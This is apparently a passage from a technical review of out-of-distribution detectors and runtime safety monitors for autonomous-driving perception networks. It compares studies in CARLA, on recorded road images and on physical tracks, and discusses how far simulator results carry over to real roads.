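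The alarm sounded in all 105 episodes. It correctly marked the images as unfamiliar every time, because none of the training images contained such painted lines. But only 69 of the episodes (66%) ended in a crash, and the alarm couldn't distinguish them from the other 36. That percentage depends more on the attacks than on the detector, since badly placed lines would have caused fewer crashes and probably just as many alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos report no drives without painted lines for this experiment, so a program that always raised an alarm would have scored the same. They leave to further research whether camera images alone can be used to predict which attacks will cause a crash.

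### From an unfamiliar image to a crash

An unfamiliar image can cause a crash only if the perception network gives a wrong output and the error affects the driving. In the emergency braking experiment, an estimate that is 2 metres too long does little harm while the stopped car is 90 metres away, because the network makes 20 new estimates every second. In the last few metres, the same error can use up the whole gap that the brakes were meant to leave. A familiar image can also produce a wrong output, and a car can crash even when every output is right, for instance if another driver hits it. Unfamiliar input, model error and system failure are therefore separate events, and a detector that is good at recognising unfamiliar input may still be poor at predicting the other two.

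In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that OOD detection has limited value because a network may generalise to new inputs, and a system may stay safe even when one of its components makes errors.

They demonstrate this with a standard control problem in which a small network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The safety rule is that for 20 steps the pole must lean less than 12 degrees and the cart must stay within 2.4 units of the centre. The margin by which a run keeps the rule is

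ρ = min over all steps of min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|).

If the pole never leans more than 5 degrees and the cart never strays more than 1 unit, the safety margin ρ is 1.4. A negative ρ means the run broke the rule. Lin and colleagues changed the gravity, the pole's length and the pole's mass, and averaged 100 simulations for each setting. They also estimated how likely each run's movements would have been under the training settings. For many settings, this likelihood dropped sharply while ρ stayed high. The controller handled different masses on average, but did worse under stronger gravity and with certain pole lengths.

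This is good evidence that unfamiliar situations can be safe, but it comes from an easy case. The runs are short, and the controller receives four exact numbers instead of an image. The likelihood estimate covers 80 numbers (four for each of 20 steps), and an estimate in that many dimensions can drop steeply after a small change. The contrast might be weaker for a detector that uses road images.

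### Predicting a broken safety rule

Lin and colleagues propose predicting the violation itself. A network predicts the car's next five states from its last five. A program then computes the predicted margin ρ̂, the smallest distance to any obstacle minus the required distance. It raises an alarm if ρ̂ is below C, an allowance for prediction errors.

Ordinary conformal prediction would set C once from calibration data, which requires exchangeability. Adaptive conformal prediction keeps adjusting it. Five steps after each prediction, the program knows the true margin and can check whether the prediction was too optimistic by more than C. It then updates a running target,

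δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. The next C is large enough to have covered a share 1 − δₜ of the past errors. With the paper's settings, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which tends to enlarge C, and each success raises δₜ by 0.0005. The two balance when one allowance in ten is too small.

The method has a guarantee that holds whatever the data look like. Over T steps, the share of failures is at most

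δ + (δ + γ)/(γT), or 10% + 21/T with these settings.

The limit is 20.5% for 200 steps, the longest run in one of the two tests, which is fairly weak for a short drive. The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so failures may cluster when the car is in danger. In the team's results, the share of safe runs drops suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

A larger allowance causes more false alarms. Lin and colleagues add incremental learning to limit them. The program saves the sequences it predicted badly, sorts them into clusters and trains an extra prediction network for each cluster. While the car drives, the program uses the network whose cluster best fits the current situation.

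Both tests took place in simulation. In one, a model racing car drives through a square hallway with lidar readings that are noisy or partly missing. In the other, a race car that was trained with one other vehicle on the track drives with up to five. The table gives recall and precision for the hardest version of each change.

| Method | Five lidar rays missing | Noisy lidar | Five other vehicles |
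|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without allowance | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Ordinary conformal allowance | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Adaptive allowance | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive allowance and incremental learning | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

The complete method warned of nearly all collisions, on average 4.75 to 4.93 steps ahead out of five possible. With missing lidar rays, the adaptive allowance didn't improve recall over the ordinary one, and the whole gain came from retraining. Retraining needs data from the new condition, so these figures apply to a car that has already driven in it. With five other vehicles, about four in ten alarms were still false. The comparison doesn't include an OOD detector, so it can't show how much better the safety monitor would do than one on the same drives.

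The most important assumption is that the monitor knows the map, the car's state and the obstacles without error. Lin and colleagues assume this deliberately, to separate safety monitoring from object detection. In their experiment, missing lidar rays disturb the car's controller but do not affect the monitor's information. In a camera-based car, however, failures start in object detection. When heavy rain made the braking system's distance estimate wrong by almost 11 metres, a monitor that relied on the same estimate would probably have predicted a safe stop.

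### Judging a monitor by the network's errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, also want to replace the question of whether an input is unfamiliar, but they look at the network's output instead of the car's future path. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its answer is correct:

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the right one. Out-of-model-scope detection means rejecting everything outside this set. The scope belongs to one particular network and changes if engineers retrain it.

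They also argue that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. In their test, a network correctly classified 93.7% of small photographs at normal brightness, 80.4% at double brightness, 55.2% at triple and 37.9% at quadruple. Any OOD cutoff along that scale is a matter of choice, but the network's answers can be judged right or wrong at any brightness without one.

The same figures show that even a perfect OOD detector would miss some of the network's errors and reject some correct answers. Given 100 ordinary photographs and 100 at double brightness, it would flag exactly the bright ones. The network makes about 6 errors on the ordinary photographs and 20 on the bright ones, so the detector catches about 76% of the errors, but 80 of its 100 alarms reject a correct answer. At four times the brightness, it catches 91% of the errors, and 62 of its 100 alarms reject a wrong answer. The detector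 flags every bright photograph in both cases, so the difference comes only from how well the network tolerates the brightness.

Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test on 27 datasets with two networks each. When the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It missed more when the images differed in appearance or had been deliberately attacked. They also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on catching errors or on detecting unfamiliar images. The monitor that caught the most errors didn't stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. Most of the CARLA comparisons rank detectors by how well they separate familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones, so they may favour a detector that isn't the best at catching errors.

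*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, also counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, whether or not the image is familiar. Even training images can be out of scope. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. Leaving such images out when fitting one of the monitors raised its recall from 0.75 to 0.77 at the same precision, a small but consistent gain.

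The definition suits classification, where an answer is right or wrong. A steering angle or a distance is always slightly off, so engineers would have to choose a tolerance, which brings back some of the arbitrariness. A fixed tolerance would also ignore the traffic, even though half a metre of error that is harmless on an empty road can be fatal beside a cyclist. Model scope is more closely related to safety than familiarity is, but it only covers errors in the network's output, not whether they lead to a driving failure.

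*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) treats an image as out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its answer normally depends, whether or not the answer is correct. This could catch a confident answer that those features don't support, but it could also reject an answer that happens to be right.

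### Three monitors on one runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the different kinds of monitor as complementary. One kind checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, using other sensors where necessary. Another flags unfamiliar data using only the input. A third uses the network's internal features or output to detect signs of an error.

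They tried all three on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor for unfamiliar images measures brightness, saturation, and the amounts of detail and edges, and rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all images.

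| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The OOD monitor was right 21% of the time, compared with about 20% for a program that rejected images at random, so on this test set its alarms contained almost no information about the network's errors. The monitor of internal features did clearly better. The monitors caught largely different errors, as Dario and colleagues stress, but together they caught only about half of the errors and rejected almost four in ten of the correct outputs. The researchers consider this loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

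### The case for an alarm about unfamiliar input

The results change when the images are badly degraded. With the heaviest noise that Dario and colleagues added, the network failed on 81.6% of the images. The monitor of internal features did worse than chance, catching only 6% of these failures while rejecting 46% of the correct outputs. This is probably because it checks the boxes the network draws around runways, and when the network misses a runway, there is no box to check. The same could happen if a driving network missed a pedestrian in the rain. The OOD monitor, which doesn't depend on the network, caught every failure.

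It did so by rejecting every image, which is sensible when four in five outputs are wrong. Rejecting so many images was less sensible when they were only mildly brightened. The network failed on 28.1% of these, and the OOD monitor caught 85% of the errors but also rejected 80% of the correct outputs. Dario and colleagues accept high rejection rates because they expect such degradation to be rare, but a car in a rainy country couldn't rely on that.

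Another argument for OOD alarms is that designers can build them without examples of failure. This is an advantage over detectors such as the one in *Trust Your Generator* (2024), whose training set includes images altered until the monitored network failed. It is less of an advantage over the monitors that Guérin and colleagues tested, which also learn only from the network's training data. They propose using the network's errors to evaluate a monitor, and any labelled test set can supply those.

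The lack of failure examples also limits what designers can measure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that they can measure such a detector's false alarm rate but not its absolute detection rate, because they can't sample everything outside the intended conditions. The detection rate of a simple check is easier to quantify. In the paper's example, half of all out-of-scope use happens outside Germany, and a location check catches 99% of those cases. The check therefore detects at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope use, even if nothing is known about the rest.

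An OOD alarm can also come before any error appears. In the *ReSonAte* run described earlier, the 11 seconds between the rise in brightness and the crash would leave plenty of time to react. But in the β-VAE experiment with sudden jumps in rain and brightness, the steering output went wrong at about the moment of the change, and the alarm came almost a second later on average. An early warning is therefore more plausible when conditions worsen gradually.

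### Planning when the models disagree

An unfamiliar scene doesn't have to end the drive if the car can still find a cautious plan. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, train several networks on the same recordings of expert driving. Each network rates how likely an expert would be to follow a proposed path. The warning signal is the variance of these ratings,

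u(y) = Var[log q(y | x)],

where x is the scene, y the path and q the likelihood that one network assigns. On familiar roads the networks should agree. In a strange scene they have little to go on, and their ratings should spread out.

The car then uses the ratings to choose its path. Suppose three networks give path A log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −10, and give path B −5 each. Path A has the better average, −4 against −5. But one network rates A as almost impossible for an expert, and the ratings have a variance of 18 for A and zero for B. A planner that compares the worst rating for each path chooses B. Filos and colleagues call this robust imitative planning. If the networks disagree too much for any path to look safe, a variant of the method queries a human expert and learns from the answer.

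Filos and colleagues also built CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar driving tasks in CARLA. It measures whether uncertainty rises with driving infractions, how many manoeuvres the car completes, and how efficiently it adapts with expert help. The first measure is much closer to the purpose of an alarm than the share of unfamiliar frames detected, because it compares uncertainty with what the car did. They report that their methods outperformed all the baselines on CARNOVEL.

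The approach can miss errors because networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. A stop sign on a billboard might well make every one of them brake. The planner also assumes that the car's exact position is known. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) tested another planner on CARNOVEL in CARLA 0.9.6 and warns that its results can't be compared with those from older CARLA versions, because rendering and pedestrian behaviour changed in 0.9.6.

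### Judging the scene together with the action

An unusual scene can be a problem or not depending on what the car does. For example, it is a mistake to brake for a stop sign pictured on a billboard or to drive on when a fire hose lies across the lane. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each combination of scene and action "normal" or "anomaly", whereas the harmful and harmless labels described earlier apply to single objects.

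Their monitor first uses a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to judge from 2.5 seconds of video whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The video ends before the decisive action. The model then receives a description of what the car did, such as "slowed to a complete stop", and checks whether that action is compatible with its earlier judgment. Continuing and slowing count as compatible with each other, but if the car should have stopped, only stopping or waiting is compatible.

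The monitor classified 83.0% of 235 clips correctly, compared with 74.5% for the same model judging the video in one step. It caught 85 of the 110 anomalies, compared with 59 for the one-step method, but raised false alarms on 15 of the 125 normal clips, compared with 9. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 generated all the clips, so none shows a real road, although documented incidents inspired some of the scenarios.

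Despite its average accuracy, the monitor is seriously weak at detecting missed hazards, which are usually more dangerous than needless reactions. In a variant with a hand-marked decision time and similar accuracy, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for an advertisement, but only 19 of 40 missed hazards, such as driving over the hose. The hard part is working out what an unusual scene requires. When the model had formed an acceptable expectation, the second stage reached the right verdict in 180 of 181 clips, and a few lines of ordinary code could apply the same rule.

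The 83.0% may also be somewhat optimistic. The clips come from only 15 families of scenarios, and the team chose part of the prompt by testing more than 30 wordings on these same clips. When the team retrained the model, it reached 93.6% on new clips from familiar scenarios but about 73% when whole groups of scenarios were new.

As tested, the monitor can't prevent a failure, because it relies on what the car has already done. The median clip also took 46.9 seconds to process on a data-centre graphics card. Comparing the expectation with the car's planned path could allow the monitor to give a warning before a failure, but Adejumo and colleagues haven't tested that.

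### What the car does after an alarm

The value of an alarm also depends on what the car can do next. In the β-VAE experiment, an alarm switched control from the steering network to CARLA's autopilot. The autopilot drives with exact information from inside the simulator, such as the course of the road, instead of camera images, so rain and brightness can't cause perception errors. No real car has such a fallback controller, and if one did, there would be no reason to let the less reliable network drive. The experiment therefore shows that the handover works in software, but not that an OOD detector makes a car safer.

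Slowing down is the mildest realistic response to an alarm. At half the speed, a car needs only a quarter of the braking distance. A false alarm then delays passengers by a few seconds, which they might tolerate several times an hour. But a slower car still follows wrong steering commands, although a person or another system has more time to correct them.

Stopping removes that problem but creates others. It suits a car park or a small robot, but a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes a hazard, so the co-design risk model described earlier penalizes needless braking. The more often a detector raises false alarms, the less suitable stopping is as a response.

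Switching to another sensor keeps the car moving if that sensor still works. An alarm that identifies its cause would be most useful here. Radar might replace the camera for measuring distances in heavy rain, but it wouldn't help if painted lines caused the steering network's error. Asking a person, as Filos and colleagues suggest, requires someone who is available and can understand the situation quickly enough.

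Because each response has its own cost, a single yes-or-no alarm is a crude basis for choosing between them. *ReSonAte* instead treats the detector's output as one input to a continuous estimate of risk. Engineers first draw a bow-tie diagram, which leads from everyday threats, through a central loss of control, to a consequence such as a collision. Barriers along the way can stop the sequence. The rate of the later event is

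R(later event) = R(earlier event) × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …,

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities that each barrier works in the current conditions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an obstacle appears twice a minute, the driving network avoids it 95% of the time, and emergency braking works in 90% of the remaining cases. The collision rate is then 2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.01 per minute. If the network's chance of success is only 50% when the OOD score is high, the rate rises tenfold, to 0.1 per minute. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* uses the formula 1 − e^(−λt) to convert a rate λ into the probability of at least one event in time t. In this example, the probability of a collision within ten minutes would rise from about 10% to 63%.

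In the CARLA version, the success of the first barriers depends on the OOD detector and on monitors for other faults. The last barrier is emergency braking, which becomes less reliable as rain increases and doesn't work at all if the radar fails. Across 600 simulated runs, the estimated risk correlated strongly with actual collisions, and each estimate added only 0.3 milliseconds to the time the monitors took. This is some of the best evidence that an OOD score can help predict crashes, but the score is only one of several inputs, and the correlation doesn't show how much it contributed.

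The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently given the measured conditions. Rain can weaken both the network and the brakes without violating this assumption, because rain is one of those conditions. An unmeasured shared cause, such as an overloaded computer, would make the real risk higher than the estimate. The probabilities come from simulation. A strong correlation doesn't show that a predicted risk of 10% means one collision in ten.

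*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents a way to calculate a confidence score for the object detector of a self-parking car. The score comes from a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each. The network combines the current weather, road type and speed with estimates of how complete the training data are and how uncertain the model is. Experts fill in the first version of the tables, and simulated drives can refine them. In a CARLA demonstration, the score changes as a script alters the weather. The paper gives no figures on whether low scores precede errors or collisions.

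Including speed is useful in principle, because slowing down could bring the car back within safe limits even if the scene stays the same. But the limits the program learned from simulated drives are hard to believe. For one combination of light, sun angle and visibility, the printed rules permit 40 km/h, rule out 50, and permit 60 if there isn't much rain, so a car following them literally might respond to an alarm by speeding up.

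## Tests on real road images and the gap between simulator and road

Researchers have tested most of these detectors on rendered roads or small robots. Some researchers have also used recorded road images, which contain real glare, clutter and weather. These trials are small, partly because researchers can't control a recorded scene as they can a simulated one.

### Streets without pedestrians

Ramakrishna and colleagues tried their β-VAE detector on nuImages, a set of 93,000 labelled road photographs taken at two per second. They used the numbers of pedestrians and vehicles as features because they had no rain or brightness setting to vary. The training images came from four scenes, with either one to five or more than five pedestrians, and the same two ranges for vehicles. An image counted as OOD if it had no pedestrians or no vehicles.

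The team followed the same design steps as in CARLA but ended up with very different settings.

| | CARLA | nuImages |
|---|---|---|
| Training scenes | 8 | 4 |
| Test images | 1,300 in five scenes | 100 in two scenes |
| Images per second | 13 | 2 |
| Martingale window | 20 images (1.5 s) | 30 images (15 s) |
| Best mutual information gap | 0.0018 | 0.0006 |
| CUSUM allowance | 14 | 2 |
| Alarm threshold | 100 | 10 |

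One test scene had 30 images of a familiar street in Singapore on a sunny day. The other had 70 images of a similar street that lacked either pedestrians or traffic. The detector raised no alarm in the familiar scene and flagged 65 of the 70 OOD images, missing the first five.

Those 65 images count as a single detection, because the running sum crossed the threshold once and stayed above it. The familiar scene also gives little evidence about false alarms, because it lasted only 15 seconds. A detector that averaged 12 false alarms a minute would have a 5% chance of raising none in that time.

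The lower alarm settings were probably necessary. In the team's plots, the axis for the logarithm of the martingale ends at 10, below the allowance of 14 used in CARLA. With the CARLA settings, the sum would apparently have stayed at zero and the detector would have missed the whole scene. The team attributes the martingale's slow growth to sun glare, trees and traffic lights in the background. The paper doesn't explain how the new settings were chosen.

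The five missed images represent 2.5 seconds, or 35 metres at 50 km/h. The delay would probably be longer on a continuous drive, because the window would already contain familiar images when the OOD scene began. In the trial, the second scene was OOD from its first image, so the window presumably contained no familiar images at the start. If every OOD image has a p-value of 0.01 and the window starts empty, the alarm sounds on the sixth image, as it did in the trial. If the window instead starts full of familiar images with p-values of 0.5, the alarm sounds on the eleventh, after about 70 metres.

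It is also unclear what the detector responded to. The pedestrian reasoner flagged all but the first nine images, which fits a street without pedestrians. But the two streets were only similar, so a difference in buildings or shadows could have had the same effect. The group's earlier β-VAEs had also failed to reconstruct pedestrians in real driving images. The traffic reasoner's output stayed low, which is right if the traffic was mostly within the training range, according to one passage of the paper, but wrong if it was mostly zero, according to another.

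The absence of pedestrians is an odd hazard to warn about, but the team chose it because they needed a feature that nuImages labels. A car with an ordinary pedestrian detector could recognize such scenes by counting pedestrians.

### What the recordings lacked

Ramakrishna and colleagues call these results preliminary and list the obstacles they met. Most arise because the method needs scenes that differ in only one feature, but in recorded data several features change together. A street with more pedestrians may also have more parked cars, longer shadows and a different sky, and a latent variable that responds to any of these will seem to respond to pedestrians. The team also had trouble finding long sequences from sunny days on similar roads, so the test scenes were short.

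The labels were also coarse. They covered foreground objects such as cars and people, and the team had to process them heavily to get a value for each feature. With a category such as "more than five pedestrians", a bus queue and a street festival get the same value.

The method selects latent variables by how much they change between consecutive images, so gaps in time are a problem. At two images per second, a car at 50 km/h moves 7 metres between photographs, and sorting the images into partitions and test sets leaves longer gaps. The measured change then depends largely on how far the car has travelled. The team also found no scenes in which one feature changes gradually, so it couldn't follow a latent variable as the number of pedestrians slowly increased. Cluttered backgrounds make these problems worse, because trees, reflections and shadows take up latent variables meant for the labelled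 features.

### A freeway and a residential street

In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) ran a larger test on recordings that Ford collected in different seasons. Their perception network uses seven camera images per second to estimate how much the car's heading changes. They trained the network and both detectors, the VAE and Deep SVDD, on one cloudy drive over freeways, overpasses and bridges. The OOD images came from a sunny drive through residential streets.

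The test had 50 familiar and 50 OOD episodes of 20 seconds each. Across twelve settings, neither detector raised a false alarm, and only one setting missed an OOD episode. The average delay was 10 to 14 frames, or 1.4 to 2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 20 to 27 metres in that time.

These are good results on an easy test. The weather and the type of road changed together, and even a crude detector can tell a street lined with houses from a freeway. All 50 OOD episodes came from the same drive, so they are closer to one example than to 50. A harder test would use a second cloudy freeway drive, on which the detector should raise no alarm.

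The false alarm result is also weakened by the paper's failure to identify the source of the familiar episodes. The images used for training and calibration cover about 10.6 minutes, while 50 episodes of 20 seconds need 16.7 minutes. If the episodes came from those images, they overlapped each other and included images used to train the detectors. Even if all the episodes were new and independent, 16.7 minutes without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of almost 11 an hour.

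As in the nuImages trial, the alarm thresholds from CARLA didn't carry over to road images. With a 20-frame window, Cai and Koutsoukos set the Deep SVDD threshold to 16 or 17 in the braking experiment but to 5 or 6 on the Ford images. A designer who tunes a detector in a simulator should therefore expect to retune it with road data.

The 2022 paper also adds saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each part of an image affects the perception network's output. Weighting the reconstruction error by these maps should make the detector less sensitive to unfamiliar details that don't affect the estimated heading, such as a strange building. On the Ford images, the maps delayed the VAE's alarms by two or three frames. The VAE had raised no false alarms without the maps, so the test couldn't show whether they prevent any.

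### Why a rendered road can be an easier test

The simulator-to-road gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) describe two ways the gap can spoil a test. A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence. One that is harder, or unrealistic in some other way, produces failures that no real car would have, and engineers waste time fixing them. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users among the differences. Some of these affect an OOD detector directly, while others change the consequences of a late alarm.

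Rain belongs partly in the second group, because CARLA's rain doesn't make the road slippery. If a wet road reduced the braking from 7 to 4 m/s², a car at 97 km/h would need 91 metres to stop instead of 52, and a one-second detection delay that was harmless in the simulator might cause a collision. Real rain also leaves drops on the windscreen, and lorries throw up spray from the wet road, but a detector trained to recognise rendered streaks has had no examples of either.

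The difference in lighting between simulator and road matters more to the detector itself. On a real road, a low sun can wash out one part of the image while the shadows turn black, and the camera keeps adjusting its exposure. When a car leaves a tunnel, the image may be far too bright for a moment, then return to normal before a 20-frame window contains enough evidence. Real images may also have no single "brightness" for a latent variable to follow, whereas those in the main β-VAE experiment probably did.

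A simulator also has a limited stock of buildings, trees and cars, so normal scenes look too much alike and anything new stands out. As an invented example, suppose that scores for familiar scenes in a simulator have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a hazard raises the score by 4. A threshold that allows 5% false alarms then catches 99% of the hazards. If normal variety on a real road raises the standard deviation to 3 and the hazard still adds 4, a threshold with the same false alarm rate catches only 38%. Ronecker and colleagues got false alarms on unusual buildings, which suggests that the effect can appear even within CARLA.

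A detector whose encoder was trained only on CARLA may also flag every real photograph, because all of them are unfamiliar to the encoder. Those flags would be correct by the definition of OOD but of no use to a driver. Designers have to retrain the encoder, choose new latent variables and set a new threshold, so the detection rate measured in CARLA doesn't apply to the new detector. Yuhas and colleagues needed local images even though their main training data were real. They trained their Duckiebot's β-VAE on 2,350 road photographs, then trained it further on 620 images from the robot's own track and calibrated it on another 620.

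The last difference is how scenes are labeled as familiar or out-of-distribution (OOD). In CARLA, the settings determine whether rain is outside the training range. Nobody can control the weather over a real city, so someone has to judge whether a drizzle is heavier than the drizzle in the training data. A laboratory allows physical control similar to CARLA's. Bansal and colleagues, for example, varied the brightness of a miniature town and treated the low and medium levels as familiar and the high level as OOD.

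### The same tests on a physical track

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) measured part of the gap between simulator and road using a 1:16 scale car and a virtual copy of the car and its 11-metre indoor track. They trained each of three lane-keeping network designs twice, once on laps driven in the simulator and once on laps driven with the physical car. Each network could drive 50 laps in the environment it was trained in without leaving the track.

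The team then added computed distortions to the camera images while the cars drove. They tested the three networks with 19 kinds of distortion at five strengths, for a total of 285 tests in each world. The table shows how many laps the cars completed without leaving the track.

| Distortion | Tests in each world | Completed in simulator | Completed on physical track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
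| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Fog, frost, snow, rain | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The totals are close partly because differences in opposite directions cancel. In individual tests, the failure was equally severe in the simulator and on the physical track 58% of the time, worse on the track 27% of the time and worse in the simulator 15% of the time. The simulator overestimated performance most when brightness, contrast and saturation were changed. Simulated cars completed 18 laps in those tests, and physical cars only 7. This is a concern for CARLA experiments, which use brightness as one of their standard changes. The weather results agree better, but almost every car failed those tests, which left little room for the results to differ. The "rain" was also an image filter in both settings, and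 no test involved a wet track.

Stocco and colleagues also measured each network's uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network, repeating the prediction and calculating how much the answers varied. In undistorted driving, uncertainty was higher on the physical car, which the team attributes to changing light, noise and other disturbances that the simulator lacks. If an OOD score behaves the same way, a threshold set on simulated drives will cause extra false alarms on real ones.

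The simulated uncertainty still contained useful information. Of 86 tests that the simulated cars passed, the physical cars failed 25. Choosing only the tests with above-median uncertainty in the simulator would have halved the physical testing and still exposed 21 of the 25 failures. A random half would have exposed about 12. (The paper describes the loss as 5%, which compares the four missed failures with all 86 tests. As a share of the failures, it is 16%.)

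"Mind the Gap" used separately trained networks in the virtual and physical worlds, so it can't isolate the effect of the images. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) comes closer. It tested one camera network, trained on real images, and one system that detects obstacles by lidar, each in the same four setups: a pure simulation, a physical car that receives rendered sensor data, a physical car whose real sensor data include some virtual objects, and a fully physical test. The table gives the number of failed runs on a difficult obstacle course and in an unfamiliar room.

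| Course and system | Simulation | Physical car, rendered input | Physical car, mixed input | Fully physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, camera | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles, lidar | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, camera | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room, lidar | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator produced both a false failure and a false pass. A camera network failed on the simulated obstacle course but drove the real one well, perhaps because it was trained on real images and the rendered ones were unfamiliar. The same network passed the simulated test of the new room, yet it left the track in all three physical runs there. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's unchanging visuals lacked the features of the room that disrupted the network.

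Engineers want an OOD alarm for scenes like the new room. Judging by the simulated runs, though, the alarm would have seemed unnecessary, because the car completed every lap.

The rendered images caused more trouble than the simulated mechanics, even though the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one with the same throttle commands. The camera network still failed all five obstacle runs when it drove a real car using rendered images. When the team gave the lidar system's planner the exact obstacle positions, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the physical track. This is fairly strong evidence that perception was the main cause for these cars, though the samples are tiny and the cars drove indoors at low speed.

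Neither study ran a latent-space OOD detector on both simulator and real road data. Their results make it doubtful that a detector's recall or false alarm rate in CARLA would stay the same on a real road, but they don't show how large the change would be.

Rankings of methods may carry over from simulator to road better than absolute scores do. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) tested driving programs trained in CARLA, first with a noisier view of the road calculated from a single camera and then on a full-scale vehicle. With the noisier view, the best program completed only 8 of 30 simulated episodes, and the rest ended because of collisions or red lights. It still ranked first at every simulated stage, and the order was the same on the vehicle. This is encouraging for CARLA studies that compare detectors, but the evidence is indirect because the paper ranked driving programs, not detectors.

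Some CARLA researchers don't claim that their results apply to real roads, and *Fail2Drive*'s developers (2026) say so explicitly. Their benchmark, which tests driving in unfamiliar situations, pairs each unfamiliar route with a familiar one at the same location and with the same traffic to isolate the effect of a single change.

### Making the images more realistic

If the camera images cause much of the gap, making them more realistic should narrow it. *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (2022) also attributes most of the gap to the images. Its neural network, trained to make CARLA images look like photographs, brought them closer to real images on a standard measure of image similarity. That measure compares whole collections of images, so it doesn't show whether a translated scene would set off a detector in the same way as the real scene.

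Stocco and colleagues tested translation on a more practical task. They needed to know how far a physical car was from the centre of its track, but only the simulator recorded this distance. So they translated simulated images into realistic ones, kept the simulator's exact position labels, and trained a network on the pairs. On real images, the network's average error was 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the track's width, so translation preserved the position of the lane markings well enough for this purpose. Translation is harder to use for detecting unfamiliar scenes, because a translator trained to produce typical photographs might remove the unusual features that the detector is supposed to detect.

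Inserting a few virtual objects into real camera images avoids most of the problem, since the road, the light and the sensor noise stay real. The mixed setup in the 2025 study reproduced the number of physical failures in every row of the table above. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) used the same idea on a real car. It tested the car with a real obstacle, then with a rendered copy in the same position, and compared the images, the obstacle detector's output and the braking. The gap was small, with a slight difference in the car's path. This looks like the best available compromise for OOD research on new objects, but it is less suited to rain or darkness, which change the entire image.

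Few researchers check whether more realistic images lead to more realistic test results. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulator and road, 76% of which tried to reduce it. Only 61 studies measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only the images can't show that better images made simulated crashes more like real ones.

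### Real fog, rain and darkness

Using data from real bad weather would avoid the simulator, but little of it has suitable labels. Li and colleagues list the main driving datasets used for OOD detection, all of which concern unfamiliar objects rather than weather. Lost and Found contains real photographs, StreetHazards is synthetic and Fishyscapes mixes the two. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) note in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that real adverse-weather test sets are small. DAWN, which covers fog, rain, snow and sand, has 1,027 images, and Foggy Driving has 101.

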